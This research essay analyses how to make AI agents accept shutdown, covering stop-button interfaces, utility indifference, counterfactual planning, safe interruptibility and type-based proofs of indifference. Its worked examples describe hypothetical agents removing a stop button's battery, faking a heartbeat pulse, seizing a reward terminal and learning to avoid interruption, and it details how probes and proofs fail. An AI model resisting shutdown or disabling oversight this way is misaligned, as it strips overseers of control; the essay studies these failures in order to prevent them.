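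Holtman makes the button a simple function of the state, and has defended this choice in discussion with critics. Engineers routinely pick out simple binary signals in both hand-written and learned models. It does not matter whether a person or a falling rock pressed the button, because the agent should stop after any press. It is better to risk an occasional unnecessary stop than to rely on a learned classifier to tell people from rocks in every emergency. For black-box models, Holtman proposes testing under normal conditions and then keeping conditions normal, for example by keeping the agent inside its factory and unfamiliar technology out. Holtman advises against building a system that rebuilds its whole way of reasoning unless there is a major breakthrough.

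The critics reply that a very capable system may be too dangerous to test even under normal conditions, and that no one can keep the outside world from changing.

Holtman seems right about the signal. An interface can require the model to predict one bit that arrives on one wire, and anyone can compare the prediction with the bit that arrives. The objection is stronger for preservation, because no wire carries a reading of whether the button works. When nobody is pressing the button, the signal is the same whether or not the battery is there. Keeping conditions normal is also harder than it sounds, because a familiar robot in a familiar factory can still do something nobody has seen it do there.

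Better hardware can narrow this gap. Holtman suggests protecting the links from some safety sensors with a heartbeat, a regular encrypted pulse whose absence reveals a fault. If the stop button sent such a pulse, a dead battery would show up in the readings within seconds, and the interface could require the model to predict the pulse. We could then check for a failure that was previously hidden, though the agent might still find a way to fake the pulse.

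### When the ontology changes

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what happens to an agent's goal when it replaces its model with a better one. A goal that refers to the movement of atoms may have no clear meaning in a quantum model, which need not contain atoms as basic objects. A shutdown predicate faces the same problem.

de Blanc's method translates new states into old ones. Let O₀ be the old set of states, O₁ the new set and U the goal defined on O₀. The method looks for a map φ from O₁ to O₀, which may give probabilities instead of a single state, and a map in the other direction. It chooses the pair that lets each model imitate the other's predictions and sensor readings as closely as possible. The translated goal is then U(φ(s)), averaged over the probabilities.

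In the test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four squares and then learns that it has five. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The best map from ten runs of a simple search sends the new right end to the old one, so the goal is preserved. The map sends the new middle square to each of the two old middle squares with probability about one half.

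That half points to a risk for the interface, though de Blanc does not draw this conclusion. If `stop_pressed` had been true on only one of the old middle squares, it would be "half true" on the new one, and laws written for true and false would no longer apply. The ends translate cleanly because the agent can see them, while the middle squares all look alike. By the same reasoning, a predicate about the stop signal should translate to a new ontology better than one about whether the button works.

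De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for models with finitely many states and unchanged sensors and actions, and takes too much computation for large models. A goal defined only by sensor readings avoids the problem of changing ontologies, because the set of possible readings stays the same. De Blanc finds such a goal unsatisfactory because the readings stand in for the things we care about, and an agent may manipulate them. In the case of shutdown, the stop signal is easy to carry from one model to the next, but the agent can cut the wire that delivers it.

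### Finding the button in a learned model

An interface could leave the internal format open and rely on someone to find each model's representation of the button after training. Accurate predictions alone do not guarantee that such a representation exists, because two models can predict the same observations with very different internal variables. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) notes that without further conditions, even unlimited data and computation cannot guarantee that a learned representation reflects the truth.

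Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one model's concept must be present in another. Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, on which both models make the same predictions, and a hidden variable Λ in one of the models. The other model may use any hidden variable that fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related. Λ is then guaranteed to be a function of that variable exactly when two conditions hold:

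- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ give no further information about each other.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

This result has the "for every model" form that a generic guarantee needs. Let Λ be whether someone has pressed the button, X₁ a lamp on the operator's desk that lights when they do, and X₂ the signal at the robot's input. While everything works, X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, so every model covered by the theorem contains Λ in some form. If the robot takes the battery, X₂ no longer shows whether anyone pressed the button, and redundancy fails. The theorem tolerates small errors, so rare battery failures do little harm, but a planner that takes the battery on purpose makes them common. The theorem also proves only that the model contains the concept, so someone still has to locate it.

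The difficulty depends on the format in which the world model stores its concepts. The forum essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that a world model should use consistent formats because it has to serve many other parts of an AI system, and that people who worked out those formats could read the whole model at once. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. When researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its statements about the tower changed, but it did not mention the tower when asked about Rome.

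Mathematical results also exist for particular training methods. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) gives conditions under which a learned representation is a linear function of the true variables. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a fact from a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, need this property. *DSReg* (2026) points out that each learned number may still mix several physical factors. If one number mixes the positions of a cup and a knife, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife.

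A linear mixture of the true variables is enough for an interface that only reads the button, since a probe can undo the mixing. A method that edits the button in the model needs the variables separated, or a way to change one without changing the others. The linear result also assumes that the true variables follow a Gaussian distribution. A button that is either up or down does not, so the result does not cover it as it stands.

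### After retraining

Retraining can break a predicate without making the model worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a network still in training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. Rotating the representation back recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. The paper concludes that anyone who monitors such a network with probes must recalibrate them.

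Suppose engineers fitted `stop_pressed` as a probe before the world model was updated. The probe still takes a state and returns true or false, so it passes the type check, and it may also obey the interface's laws. But its answers may no longer have anything to do with the button, in which case a proof that relies on them covers the wrong variable.

A better interface requires each update to include the predicate. Training would have to produce a new srp along with the new model, with the stop signal among the predicted readings, so that the predicate changes with the representation. An automatic check could then compare predicted and actual signals before the planner uses the update. For a model that learns after every observed transition, as in *AdaJEPA*, this check would have to run just as often, and the planner would keep using the old model until the new one passes.

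Such a check can be quick, but it only covers accuracy on sensor readings. An update can also change what the model predicts about actions nobody has tried, such as taking the battery, and new readings from a robot doing its normal work will not reveal that change. Someone has to repeat the action tests as well, or the shutdown proof must not rely on the condition they check.

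## Proving it from the planner's type

Type conditions alone let us prove little about a world model but much more about the planner. If the planner's code must work for every possible type of state, then it can't depend on how a particular model stores its states. This follows from the parametricity theorem in programming language theory. The resulting proof covers every model at once and doesn't require reading the planner's algorithm. But it only shows that the planner ignores the stop button when pressing it doesn't change the predicted rewards, and pressing a working stop button usually does change them.

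### A theorem from a type

In his early work on parametricity, Reynolds started from the belief that a program's meaning should never depend on how the computer represents its basic types. His later paper, *Types, Abstraction and Parametric Polymorphism* (1983), opens with a story about two professors who teach complex numbers. One defines a complex number by two coordinates, the other by a length and an angle. After the first class, the registrar's office swaps their students by mistake. Nothing goes wrong, because from then on both professors use only the operations they have defined, such as addition and multiplication.

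Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, showed how to get theorems about particular functions from this principle. Take a function r that turns a list into another list and works for every type of list element. It has no operations on the elements, so all it can do is rearrange, drop or repeat them. Let a be any function that converts one element into another, and let "map a" apply it to each element of a list. Then the order of the two steps makes no difference:

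r(map a (xs)) = map a (r(xs))

If r reverses a list and a converts letters to their character codes, [a, b, c] becomes [99, 98, 97] whichever is applied first. The equation fails for a function that removes odd numbers. Removing them from [1, 2, 3] and then adding one to each remaining number gives [3], while adding one first gives [2, 3, 4] and then [2, 4]. The theorem doesn't apply to this function, because a function that tests for oddness works only on numbers and so has a different type.

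To get equations like this for other types, Wadler follows Reynolds and reads each type as a relation between two versions of the data:

- Two values of a known type, such as a number, are related only if they are equal.
- Two lists are related if they have the same length and their elements are related in order.
- Two functions are related if they turn related inputs into related outputs.
- Code that works for every type X must respect every possible relation between two choices of X.

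The parametricity theorem states that every program in the language is related to itself in this sense. Kavvos (2018) gives a compact version for a single function f: if x and y are indistinguishable, so are f(x) and f(y).

Some programs also receive operations on the unknown type, so the relation must respect those operations. A sorting function, for example, receives a rule for comparing two elements. Wadler shows that converting the elements before sorting gives the same result as converting them afterward, as long as the conversion preserves their order. A planner also receives the world model's operations as inputs, so the relation must respect those too.

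### The same theorem for a planner

Suppose the planner has this type:

```
plan : for every type S,
         next   : S, Action -> probabilities of the next S
         reward : S, Action -> Number
         now    : S
       -> Action
```

We derived the following theorem by applying Wadler's method to this type, and we know of no published shutdown theorem of this form. Take two world models with state types S₁ and S₂, and any relation R between their states. Suppose that whenever s₁ R s₂, the following holds for every action a:

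- **Rewards agree:** reward₁(s₁, a) = reward₂(s₂, a)
- **Transitions preserve R:** next₁(s₁, a) and next₂(s₂, a) give matching probabilities to related states

Then the planner picks the same action in related states:

if s₁ R s₂, then plan(next₁, reward₁, s₁) = plan(next₂, reward₂, s₂)

The two conditions, together with s₁ R s₂, mean that all three inputs are related. By parametricity, the outputs are related too. An output is an action, and Action is a known type, so related outputs are equal.

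Computer scientists call a relation like R a bisimulation. For a planner that maximises total reward exactly, we could prove much the same thing without types, by working backwards from the last step. The type extends the result to planners that approximate, discount later rewards or contain bugs. Any planner of this type can use the model only as a branching tree of actions, probabilities and rewards. (Wadler's manuscript *Recursive types for free!* (1990) covers the theory needed when such a tree never ends.)

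### Probabilities and ties

"Matching probabilities" needs a careful definition. Suppose `next` returns a list of states with their probabilities. One model might list "working, button up" at 0.5 and "working, button down" at 0.5, while another has no button and lists "working" at 1. Both give "working" a total probability of 1, but their lists have different lengths, so the rule for lists does not relate them. The rule should not relate them, because a planner of this type could count the entries and choose its action based on the count.

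We can prevent this by replacing `next` with an operation that never reveals the list. Let `expect(s, a, f)` return the average of f over the states that may follow s after action a, where f is any function from states to numbers. The condition on transitions becomes:

if f₁ and f₂ give equal numbers on related states, then expect₁(s₁, a, f₁) = expect₂(s₂, a, f₂)

The model with the button and the model without it now satisfy the condition, since averaging two equal numbers changes nothing. The planner can still do its job. The battery robot's planner needs only

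value₀(s) = 0

valueₖ(s) = the maximum over a of [ reward(s, a) + expect(s, a, valueₖ₋₁) ]

and then chooses the action that attains the maximum for k = 3.

Ties don't affect the proof if the planner takes the first of the best actions in a fixed list, because both runs use the same list. If it breaks ties at random, the random number must be an input to the planner, with the same value in both runs. If the planner samples possible futures, the two models must return related states when given the same random numbers.

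Rounding can make the theorem's condition fail, although the theorem itself remains true. Computers usually add decimals with small errors that depend on the order of addition, so two models that divide up the same probabilities differently can give averages that differ in the last digit. That difference is enough to turn a tie into a preference. Exact fractions avoid the problem but make planning slower.

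The theorem also doesn't allow for the ordinary prediction errors that a learned model always has. A planner of this type could work when the reward is exactly 10 and take the battery when it is 10.001. To allow for errors, we have to know something about the algorithm as well as its type. If a planner maximises total reward over n steps and each predicted reward is off by at most ε, each total is off by at most nε. The best action therefore stays the same if its total leads by more than 2nε. With a lead of 4 over three steps, the planner can tolerate reward errors of up to about 0.66 per step, provided the transition probabilities are exact.

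Two published results are fairly close to this theorem in purpose. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) studies when an agent that goes to a shutdown state in one setting will also do so in a similar one. This is closer to what engineers need, since similarity is easier to achieve than an exact match. However, the paper's definition allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while as long as it shuts down later. The impossibility proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* covers a class of environments, but it depends on what the rewards are and uses an action that permanently replaces them with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. Neither result relies on the type of the planner's code.

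### What the theorem proves about the robot

Suppose pressing the battery robot's button only lights a lamp on the operator's desk, and the robot carries on working. Each state is a pair (w, b), where w is everything that matters for the work and b is whether the button is down. Let R relate any two states with the same w. The rewards agree because they depend only on w and the action. The transitions preserve R because the button has no effect on the next w.

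So the planner must choose the same action whether the button is up or down. Its choice also stays the same across models that make different predictions about the button. For example, one model may predict a press with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0, or they may differ on whether taking the battery disables the lamp. With the battery worth 6, the reward-maximising planner works first in all of these models.

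As with indifference, this does not ensure preservation. If the battery is worth 12, the planner takes it for its own sake in all of these models.

If a press stops the robot, as in the original example, then in step 2 a running robot earns 10 and a stopped robot earns nothing. Any relation that pairs these two states breaks the condition that rewards agree, so the theorem no longer shows that the planner ignores the button. It also doesn't show that the planner will resist, because the reward-maximising planner's choice still depends on the press probability.

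This planner has no `stop_pressed` operation and no access to the bits that represent the button. It still takes the battery because the button affects the rewards. The abstract type hides how the model represents the button, but the planner can still predict what happens when somebody presses it.

Rewarding the robot for being stopped can make the theorem apply again, but the timing of the reward matters. Suppose a stopped robot receives 10 in each of steps 2 and 3. A running robot can only work in those steps, and it also receives 10 for each. The rewards then match at every step, so we can relate running states to stopped ones. Every planner of this type must make the same choice whatever the press probability, even if it discounts later rewards or looks only one step ahead.

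By contrast, a single payment of 20 in step 2 leaves only some planners indifferent to being stopped. A planner that simply adds up rewards is indifferent, but one that halves the value of rewards with each later step would value the payment at 20 and the two steps of work at only 15, so it would rather be stopped. The type permits both planners, so indifference under the single payment cannot be proved from the type.

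Rewards at each step still have to follow the model's predictions. Holtman's approach instead deletes the button's effect from the plan, which makes the condition hold by changing the model the planner uses.

The theorem is more useful for carrying verified choices over from one model to another than for proving indifference. Suppose we have verified the planner's choices on a small, readable model of the robot. If a suitable R relates a learned model to the small one, the planner makes the same choices with the learned model, even if its states are lists of hundreds of numbers. An update that rotates those numbers doesn't change those choices, provided it also changes the model's operations to match, whereas such a rotation can ruin a probe. But someone still has to establish R for every action that matters, and we can't learn from a record of normal work what happens when the robot takes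 the battery.

### The button as a secret

Security researchers were studying a very similar property, noninterference, long before anyone applied it to planners. A program satisfies noninterference if its secret inputs have no effect on its public outputs. Bowman and Ahmed (2015) explain in *Noninterference for Free* that a function from a secret true-or-false value to a public one must be constant if it satisfies this property. In our case, the button's state is the secret input and the planner's action is the public output.

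Noninterference and parametricity are naturally connected, since code that cannot inspect a value cannot leak it, but proving the connection is harder than it looks. Tse and Zdancewic tried to derive noninterference from parametricity for the dependency core calculus, a small language that tracks which data a result depends on. They translated a protected value into a function that yields its contents only to code holding a key. *Proving Noninterference by a Fully Complete Translation to the Simply Typed λ-Calculus* (Shikuma and Igarashi, 2008) gives a counterexample. In the translated language, code that had received a key could use it to open another protected value and return the contents without protection, which the original language forbids.

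Noninterference was true, and Shikuma and Igarashi point out that there is a direct proof. The error was assuming that the translated types ruled out as much as the original ones. Bowman and Ahmed repaired the approach with a richer translation, in which a protected value passes its contents only to code that comes with a proof that the code's result is protected. A planner's type needs the same scrutiny, because it may appear to hide the state while the programming language offers some way to inspect it.

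Later proofs are simpler. *Simple Noninterference from Parametricity* (Algehed and Bernardy, 2019) derives noninterference for a variant of the same calculus, with all results checked in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs. *Dynamic IFC Theorems for Free!* (Algehed, Bernardy and Hriţcu, 2020) extends the method to software libraries that track secrets while a program runs. The formal development for two libraries took less than a thousand lines in total, and the proof for one of them was about a tenth as long as an earlier, partial proof. So proving a planner's theorem by computer need not take much work, at least if the planner is written in a suitable language.

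### Letting some information through

Strict noninterference is too strong for most programs. A password checker, for example, has to reveal whether the guess was right, which depends on the password. Security researchers call the controlled release of secret information "declassification."

Ngo, Naumann and Rezk (2020), in *Type-based Declassification for Free*, express release policies as ordinary types. In one example, a program may learn only whether a secret integer is odd or even. The program receives the integer at an unknown type α, along with one function that takes an α and returns its remainder after division by 2. The program can store the integer and pass it around, but can learn about it only through that function. If the program passes the standard type checker, it satisfies the policy.

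The planner's type has the same form. S is the unknown type, and the functions that return ordinary numbers from it are the release policy. Hiding the button was not enough because `reward` is one of these functions, and when a press stops the robot, the planner can infer the press from the predicted rewards.

If `stop_pressed` were added to the planner's inputs, related states would have to agree about whether the button is down, and the planner could react to the button in any way, good or bad, without violating the theorem. Giving the planner the vector of predicted sensor readings from the previous section has the same effect if the vector includes the stop signal. We wanted the signal there so that people could check the model's predictions. It therefore makes sense to give the checker the full vector and the planner a shorter one that omits the signal.

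Cruz and Tanter (2019) warn in *Existential Types for Relaxed Noninterference* that whoever writes the release functions is responsible for what they reveal. A function that returns the password unchanged still type-checks. For a world model, the equivalent mistake is a convenient function, perhaps called `features`, that returns the whole internal state as a list of numbers. The planner's type still begins "for every type S", but it no longer hides any of the state from the planner.

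Cruz and Tanter also use types to control the order of operations. In their example, a program can ask whether a user's salary has six digits only after it has obtained a token by entering the right password. A similar token can guarantee response. Suppose the planner has to return a command, and receives only these ways to make one:

```
check : -> a permit, or nothing if the stop signal is on
act   : permit, Action -> Command
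idle  : Command
```

If Permit and Command are abstract types to the planner, it cannot create values of either type itself. When the signal is on, no permit exists, so the only command the planner can return is `idle`. By parametricity, this holds for every world model and every planner of this type, wherever the planner calls `check`. Permits must expire after each step, or a planner with a memory could save one and use it later. The proof establishes no more than the one-line check did, and a planner that never returns a command is still a problem. The proof's advantage is that the type checker enforces the stop even when several programmers keep changing the planner.

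Full parametricity is limiting in practice because the planner can't do arithmetic on the states. Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich (2026), in *The Duality of Information Flow*, relax this restriction by attaching labels to ordinary data. A program can add numbers labelled "secret", and the result carries the same label. Another kind of label forbids a result from depending on a given source, and the type checker rejects the program if it does. They prove that their system satisfies full noninterference even though it allows controlled release, and they checked the proof in Lean, another proof-checking language.

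We could label the button's data and forbid the planner's chosen action from depending on it. This would work well for a hand-written model that stores that data separately. In a learned model, information about the button may be spread over every number in the state. The label would then cover the whole state, and the type checker would reject almost any planner that uses the state.

### What breaks the proof

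Parametricity is a property of a programming language, and most languages lack it because they include features that break it, most of which programmers like. Ngo and colleagues call this a major impediment to using types for security, and suggest restricting programs to the parts of a language where parametricity holds.

One is the ability to inspect types while the program runs. *Generalizing Parametricity Using Information Flow* (Washburn and Weirich, 2005) gives the example of a module that stores employee records and offers no way to read a salary. With type inspection, another module can convert a record back to its underlying format and read the salary, or create a fake employee with a salary of −10. A planner could similarly read the button directly from a world model's state, or construct a state in which the button doesn't work and have the model predict what would follow.

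Restricting which modules may inspect a type does not solve this. Washburn and Weirich describe a module C that may inspect module B's type but not module A's. If B defines its type to be the same as A's, C gets information about A without permission. In an agent, B might be a debugging tool that is allowed to read states and passes what it reads to the planner. Washburn and Weirich solve this by labeling the type information itself, so that anything that depends on it carries the label. Neis, Dreyer and Rossberg (2009) discuss another approach in *Non-Parametric Parametricity*, which creates a fresh name for each abstract type while the program runs and uses that name in place of the real type during inspection.

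The proof fails even if the planner can only test whether two states are equal. Wadler shows that with a universal equality test, the parametricity theorem holds only for conversions that never merge two different values, and the relation we used for the lamp merges every pair of states that differ only in the button. Many search programs have this problem because they keep a table of visited states, and looking up a state requires an equality test. We can instead pass in a test that compares only the parts of a state relevant to the work, just as Wadler's sorting function receives its comparison from outside.

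The theorem is also weaker in a language with unlimited recursion, where a program may run forever. In such a language, the relation has to relate computations that never finish to each other. If one model hangs when the button is down and the other does not, the planner may behave differently on the two. A planner with a fixed number of steps avoids the problem. In 1989 Wadler thought it would be valuable to study languages that ban or restrict recursion, but regarded practical ones as unexplored. Agda, in which every program terminates, is now an obvious candidate.

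A planner may also learn about the button through side effects, such as reading a file, a camera or a shared variable, without going through the model's interface. Algehed and colleagues note that most of the libraries they discuss rely on a restricted form of the language Haskell, which lets the type system control all side effects except non-termination.

Types usually don't track running time, so information about the button can reach the planner through it. Suppose a planner simulates as many futures as it can in 50 milliseconds, and the model runs more slowly when the button is down. The planner then completes fewer simulations and may choose a different action, even though the model has passed it no forbidden value. We can close this channel by fixing the number of simulations instead of the time, but a robot that has to react quickly may not be able to wait for them all to finish.

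The most serious difficulty comes from training the planner together with its model. A neural network that takes the model's 512 internal numbers and outputs an action works for only one type S, and has learned what those particular numbers mean. Like the function that removes odd numbers, it has the wrong type, so the theorem does not apply. The same is true if only part of the planner is learned, such as a network that estimates the long-term value of a state. We can treat that network as another release function, but then related states must receive equal values, and ordinary training does not ensure this.

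A simple test can reveal the problem by shuffling the internal numbers of the model's states and adjusting the model's operations so that they give the same answers as before. A planner with the right type will choose the same actions, while a network trained on the old arrangement will probably fail. Passing the test does not prove parametricity, since the planner might depend on some feature of the representation that shuffling doesn't change.

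Learning and parametricity are compatible if the network receives only the outputs of the model's operations, such as predicted rewards, and not the states themselves. This restriction loses some of the efficiency that makes joint training attractive. An agent with no separate planner has no boundary at which to impose the type. *General agents contain world models* shows how to recover an approximate world model from such an agent's behaviour, but this does not separate the model from the code that chooses actions.

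## Removing the stop button from the agent's plans

The battery robot resists shutdown because its planner predicts that a button press will reduce its reward, and the planner's type doesn't change that prediction. Researchers have tried to remove this predicted loss from the planner's calculations in two ways: by giving the agent extra reward to make up for what it loses, and by having it plan as if the button did nothing. For a very wide range of world models, we can prove that either method makes the agent indifferent to a press, but neither protects the button itself.

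### Paying the agent back

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. Before defecting, a capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would probably skip that step, because the plan is simpler without it.

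Setting the two values equal by hand would require knowing what defection is worth to the AI. Armstrong uses the AI's own calculations instead. Let X be a chance event that sets off the detonator when X = 1. Group the possible futures by their history up to X. Within each group, let U₁ be the average utility of the futures with X = 1, and U₀ the average of those with X = 0. Each future with X = 1 then gets a new utility,

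v = u − U₁ + U₀

and all other futures keep their old one. Both halves of every group now average U₀. Armstrong proves that before X happens, the AI makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X = 1.

For the battery robot, let X be the press. If the robot worked in step 1, futures with a press average 10 and futures without one average 30. A future with a press is therefore now worth 10 − 10 + 30 = 30. Working is worth 30 and taking the battery is worth 26, whatever the probability of a press.

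Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement for X to an ordinary event, because if the AI worked out in advance that X = 0 was impossible, computing U₀ would mean dividing zero by zero. This is a problem for a stop button, since a good world model may sometimes be certain that a person is about to press it.

A forum note, *indifference utility functions*, compares two futures that both contain a press. In one the press changes the agent's utility function as intended, and in the other it fails to. The agent's compensation is

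C = E(old utility | press, change fails) − E(new utility | press, change succeeds)

which for the robot is 20 − 0 = 20. If the button has a small probability ε of failing, the first average is always well defined. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, presents an indifferent agent for a related problem, in which agents that learn their values from people have a motive to manipulate what they are taught.

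*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) instead treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, rather than an event in its environment. When the interruption signal arrives, a separate rule chooses the action, and the learning algorithm handles the result as if the agent had chosen that action itself. The paper illustrates the problem this is meant to solve with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outdoors and carry it in. The robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

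An agent is safely interruptible if its choices still converge to the ones that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Suppose an agent counts the reward at each step half as much as the reward at the step before. One loop of actions gives a reward of 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. Another gives 1 per step, for a total of 2, but it passes through a state where people may interrupt the agent. If they do so at least half the time, the second loop is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in the first loop, where nobody can interrupt it, and so is not safely interruptible.

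Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. This algorithm estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and its updates assume that the best action comes next, even if an interruption forced a different one. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually came next in its updates. It isn't safely interruptible, but a simple modification makes it so.

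The proof requires that the signal sometimes fail to interrupt the agent, because otherwise the agent may never learn what lies beyond an interruption. The probability of failure can shrink toward zero. The proof also requires, as Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation*, that the states not include the agent or its shutdown signals. A world model that predicts button presses does not meet this second requirement, so a planning agent needs some other way to keep the stop button out of its calculations.

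### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Round nodes stand for facts about the world, square nodes for decisions and diamond nodes for rewards. An arrow from one node to another means the second may depend on the first. Each round or diamond node has a function that computes its value, or the probabilities of its values, from the nodes with arrows into it. Since the arrows never form a loop, a program can simulate the diagram by filling in each node after the nodes that point to it. The best policy is the rule for the square nodes that gives the highest average total reward.

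Anyone can define a counterfactual world by redrawing part of a diagram. Holtman starts with a diagram of a game in which a player adds the numbers on a green die and a red die, then redraws it with a red die that has a six on every face. The average score rises from 7 to 9.5. Nobody has to explain where the new die came from, because the second diagram is a different model.

In the battery robot's diagram, two paths lead from its first decision to its later reward:

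```
decision -> does the button work? -> is the robot stopped? -> reward
decision -------------------------------------------------> reward
```

The upper path gives the robot its reason to disable the button. Holtman cuts that path in the diagram the planner uses but leaves the real button connected.

### Planning as if the button did nothing

Holtman calls this counterfactual planning. In simplified form, the stop-button agent runs this code at every step:

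```
if stop_pressed(state): mode = stop
if mode == stop: return NULL_ACTION
return the first action of the best plan in the planning world
```

The first two lines are the response check from earlier with a memory added, and they stop the robot when somebody presses the real button. The planning world has no `mode`, so if a plan leads to a press, the button goes down in the predicted future but the planner keeps choosing actions as before. The planner therefore has no direct incentive to prevent the press, and neither does the real robot, because it does what the planner chose.

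Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world, which maximises reward and cannot be stopped there, from the agent in the real world, which only carries out the resulting policy. Holtman argues that people confuse the two when they object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button could keep it from its reward, and would remove it. This reply seems right for an agent whose actions all come from an explicit planner. It is less reassuring for a single trained network, where nobody can identify the code that does the planning.

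### The path theorem

Holtman defines indifference for a node X in a planning diagram p. Make a copy of the diagram, q, in which X ignores its usual inputs and takes its value from some probability distribution D. The planner is indifferent to X if and only if, for every D,

U_p = U_q

where U is the expected total reward under the best policy.

Two more definitions are needed. X is downstream of the policy if a path of arrows leads from some decision to X. X is on a path to value if a path of arrows leads from a decision, through X, to a reward. The theorem is:

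**If X is downstream of the policy and not on a path to value, the planner is indifferent to X.**

Holtman considers this almost a tautology, and the proof is short. Some path leads from a decision to X. If another path led from X to a reward, the two together would form a path to value, which we have ruled out. So no reward depends on X, even indirectly, and changing X can't change the expected reward of any policy or the best total. The theorem is restricted to nodes "downstream" of a decision because changing other nodes, such as the weather, may still change the rewards, even though the weather is not on a path to value if no decision affects it.

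The stop signal X can also affect rewards through later decisions. If the planner can observe the signal before choosing its next action, a path leads from the signal through that action to the reward. Holtman therefore also deletes the arrows from the signal to the decisions.

The proof uses only the arrows and never mentions the functions at the nodes, so it holds for every learned transition function. Suppose the model splits each state into a signal i and everything else, x. Holtman redirects the arrows that leave future signals so that they start at the present signal, i₀. Each step of the plan then computes

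next x from L(x, i₀, a), and the reward from R(x, i₀, next x)

where L is the learned function and a is the action. L may be accurate, badly wrong or about to change in the next update, but it never receives a future signal. This is a generic guarantee of indifference, and its interface is modest: the model must keep the signal in a separate slot and let the planner fill that slot with the present value.

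The rewiring also meets the condition of the parametricity theorem, so the result extends to planners of the right type that don't find the best policy.

### Ten paperclips against 10^10000

Holtman's main example is an agent with an input terminal, where people can enter a better reward function when they find a fault in the current one. The terminal may also have a stop button that sends a reward function prepared for emergencies. At every step, the function in the terminal determines the agent's reward.

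The first function assigns a value of 1 to each new paperclip. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use its actuators to enter a new function that assigns a value of 10^10000 to every outcome.

| Action | Reward now | Next reward if the plan uses the future signal | Next reward if the plan uses the present signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | At most 10 | At most 10 |
| Enter the new function | 0 | 10^10000 | At most 10 |

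An agent that plans with the future signal enters the new function. Even with only a 1% chance of beating people who tried to stop it, it would start the fight, because the attempt would have an expected value of 10^9998. An agent that plans with the present signal would lose 10 paperclips and gain nothing by entering the function, so it makes paperclips.

When people change the reward function, the agent uses the new one the next time it plans. It neither resists the change nor tries to bring it about. The terminal's physical parts, however, belong to x and can still affect the rewards.

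### The same interface with a better battery

With the stop deleted from its plan, the battery robot expects to work for all three steps. Working first is worth 30 and taking the battery is worth 6 + 20 = 26, so it works first. The probability of a button press no longer appears in the calculation, and a longer job doesn't change the decision.

In a second model, the battery is worth 12 in step 1, perhaps because this robot can use it to power a tool.

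| Battery's value | Is the stop in the plan? | Work first | Take the battery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 20 | 26 | Battery |
| 6 | No | 30 | 26 | Work |
| 12 | Yes | 20 | 32 | Battery |
| 12 | No | 30 | 32 | Battery |

In the last row, the planner is indifferent to the signal, but the button is still lost, as it was when the robot received 20 for being stopped.

Both models meet the interface, but with one of them the planner destroys the button. A proof that relies only on this interface therefore cannot show that the planner preserves the button, although it can show indifference for every model that meets the interface.

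We could add a condition that disabling the button never earns more than the best alternative, but a perfectly accurate model fails that condition if the battery really is worth 12.

Holtman's 2019 simulations show the same thing in the car factory. An agent designed to be indifferent could press its stop button or disable it completely, and either action multiplied that step's car production by a set factor. When the factor was 0.99, the agent did neither. At 1.00, it was indifferent between building cars, pressing the button and disabling it. At 1.01, it always pressed or disabled the button.

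A paperclip agent that is indifferent to its terminal's signal might still take the terminal apart for spare parts or scrap metal. Holtman's solution is to put the terminal far from the factory and keep a steady supply of parts and metal nearby. For the battery robot, this could be a shelf of spare batteries. If a spare is also worth 12 and the longer trip to the button reduces the value by 1, taking a spare is worth 32 and taking the button's battery is worth 31. This works as long as someone keeps the shelf stocked and the model predicts that the spares are there. Both conditions are specific to one robot in one building, so a proof that uses them is no longer generic.

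The counterfactual planner has another safeguard, which stops the agent if the total reward of its best plan exceeds a limit, U_max. Holtman intended it for sudden jumps in an agent's power, but it can also help with the battery. With a limit of 30, the robot that values the battery at 12 stops before it does anything, because its best plan is worth 32. However, the limit has to be close to what the robot earns by working. On a slow day when the first step's work earns only 7, working is worth 27. If the battery is worth 9, the plan that includes it is worth 29, so the robot chooses that plan, which is worth more than working but is still below the limit.

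Indifference can also make an agent neglect its safety equipment. In another of the 2019 simulations, something was going to disable the electric car line, which the agent would need only after the stop button was pressed. The agent could have prevented this by giving up one car, but it didn't. For the same reason, a robot that plans as if the button did nothing won't stop work to replace the button's dying battery. Holtman's remedy was a penalty of 10,000 in any state where the agent could no longer do reasonably well after a press.

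### Learning about a press that fails

The code guarantees that the robot responds to the stop button by making it output only the null action once somebody presses the button. The record therefore has no example of the robot trying to work while the button is down. This is a problem for the world model because the stop-button planner must predict what would happen in that case.

A model could learn that no work gets done while the button is down, whatever action the planner proposes. This would fit the record perfectly. Nam and colleagues found that a model's predictions depended less on actions where the training behaviour was most predictable, and a robot that always does nothing is completely predictable. With this model, the planner takes the stop into account again. Working first is again worth 20 and taking the battery is worth 26, so the robot takes the battery. We derived this case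 from Holtman's definitions.

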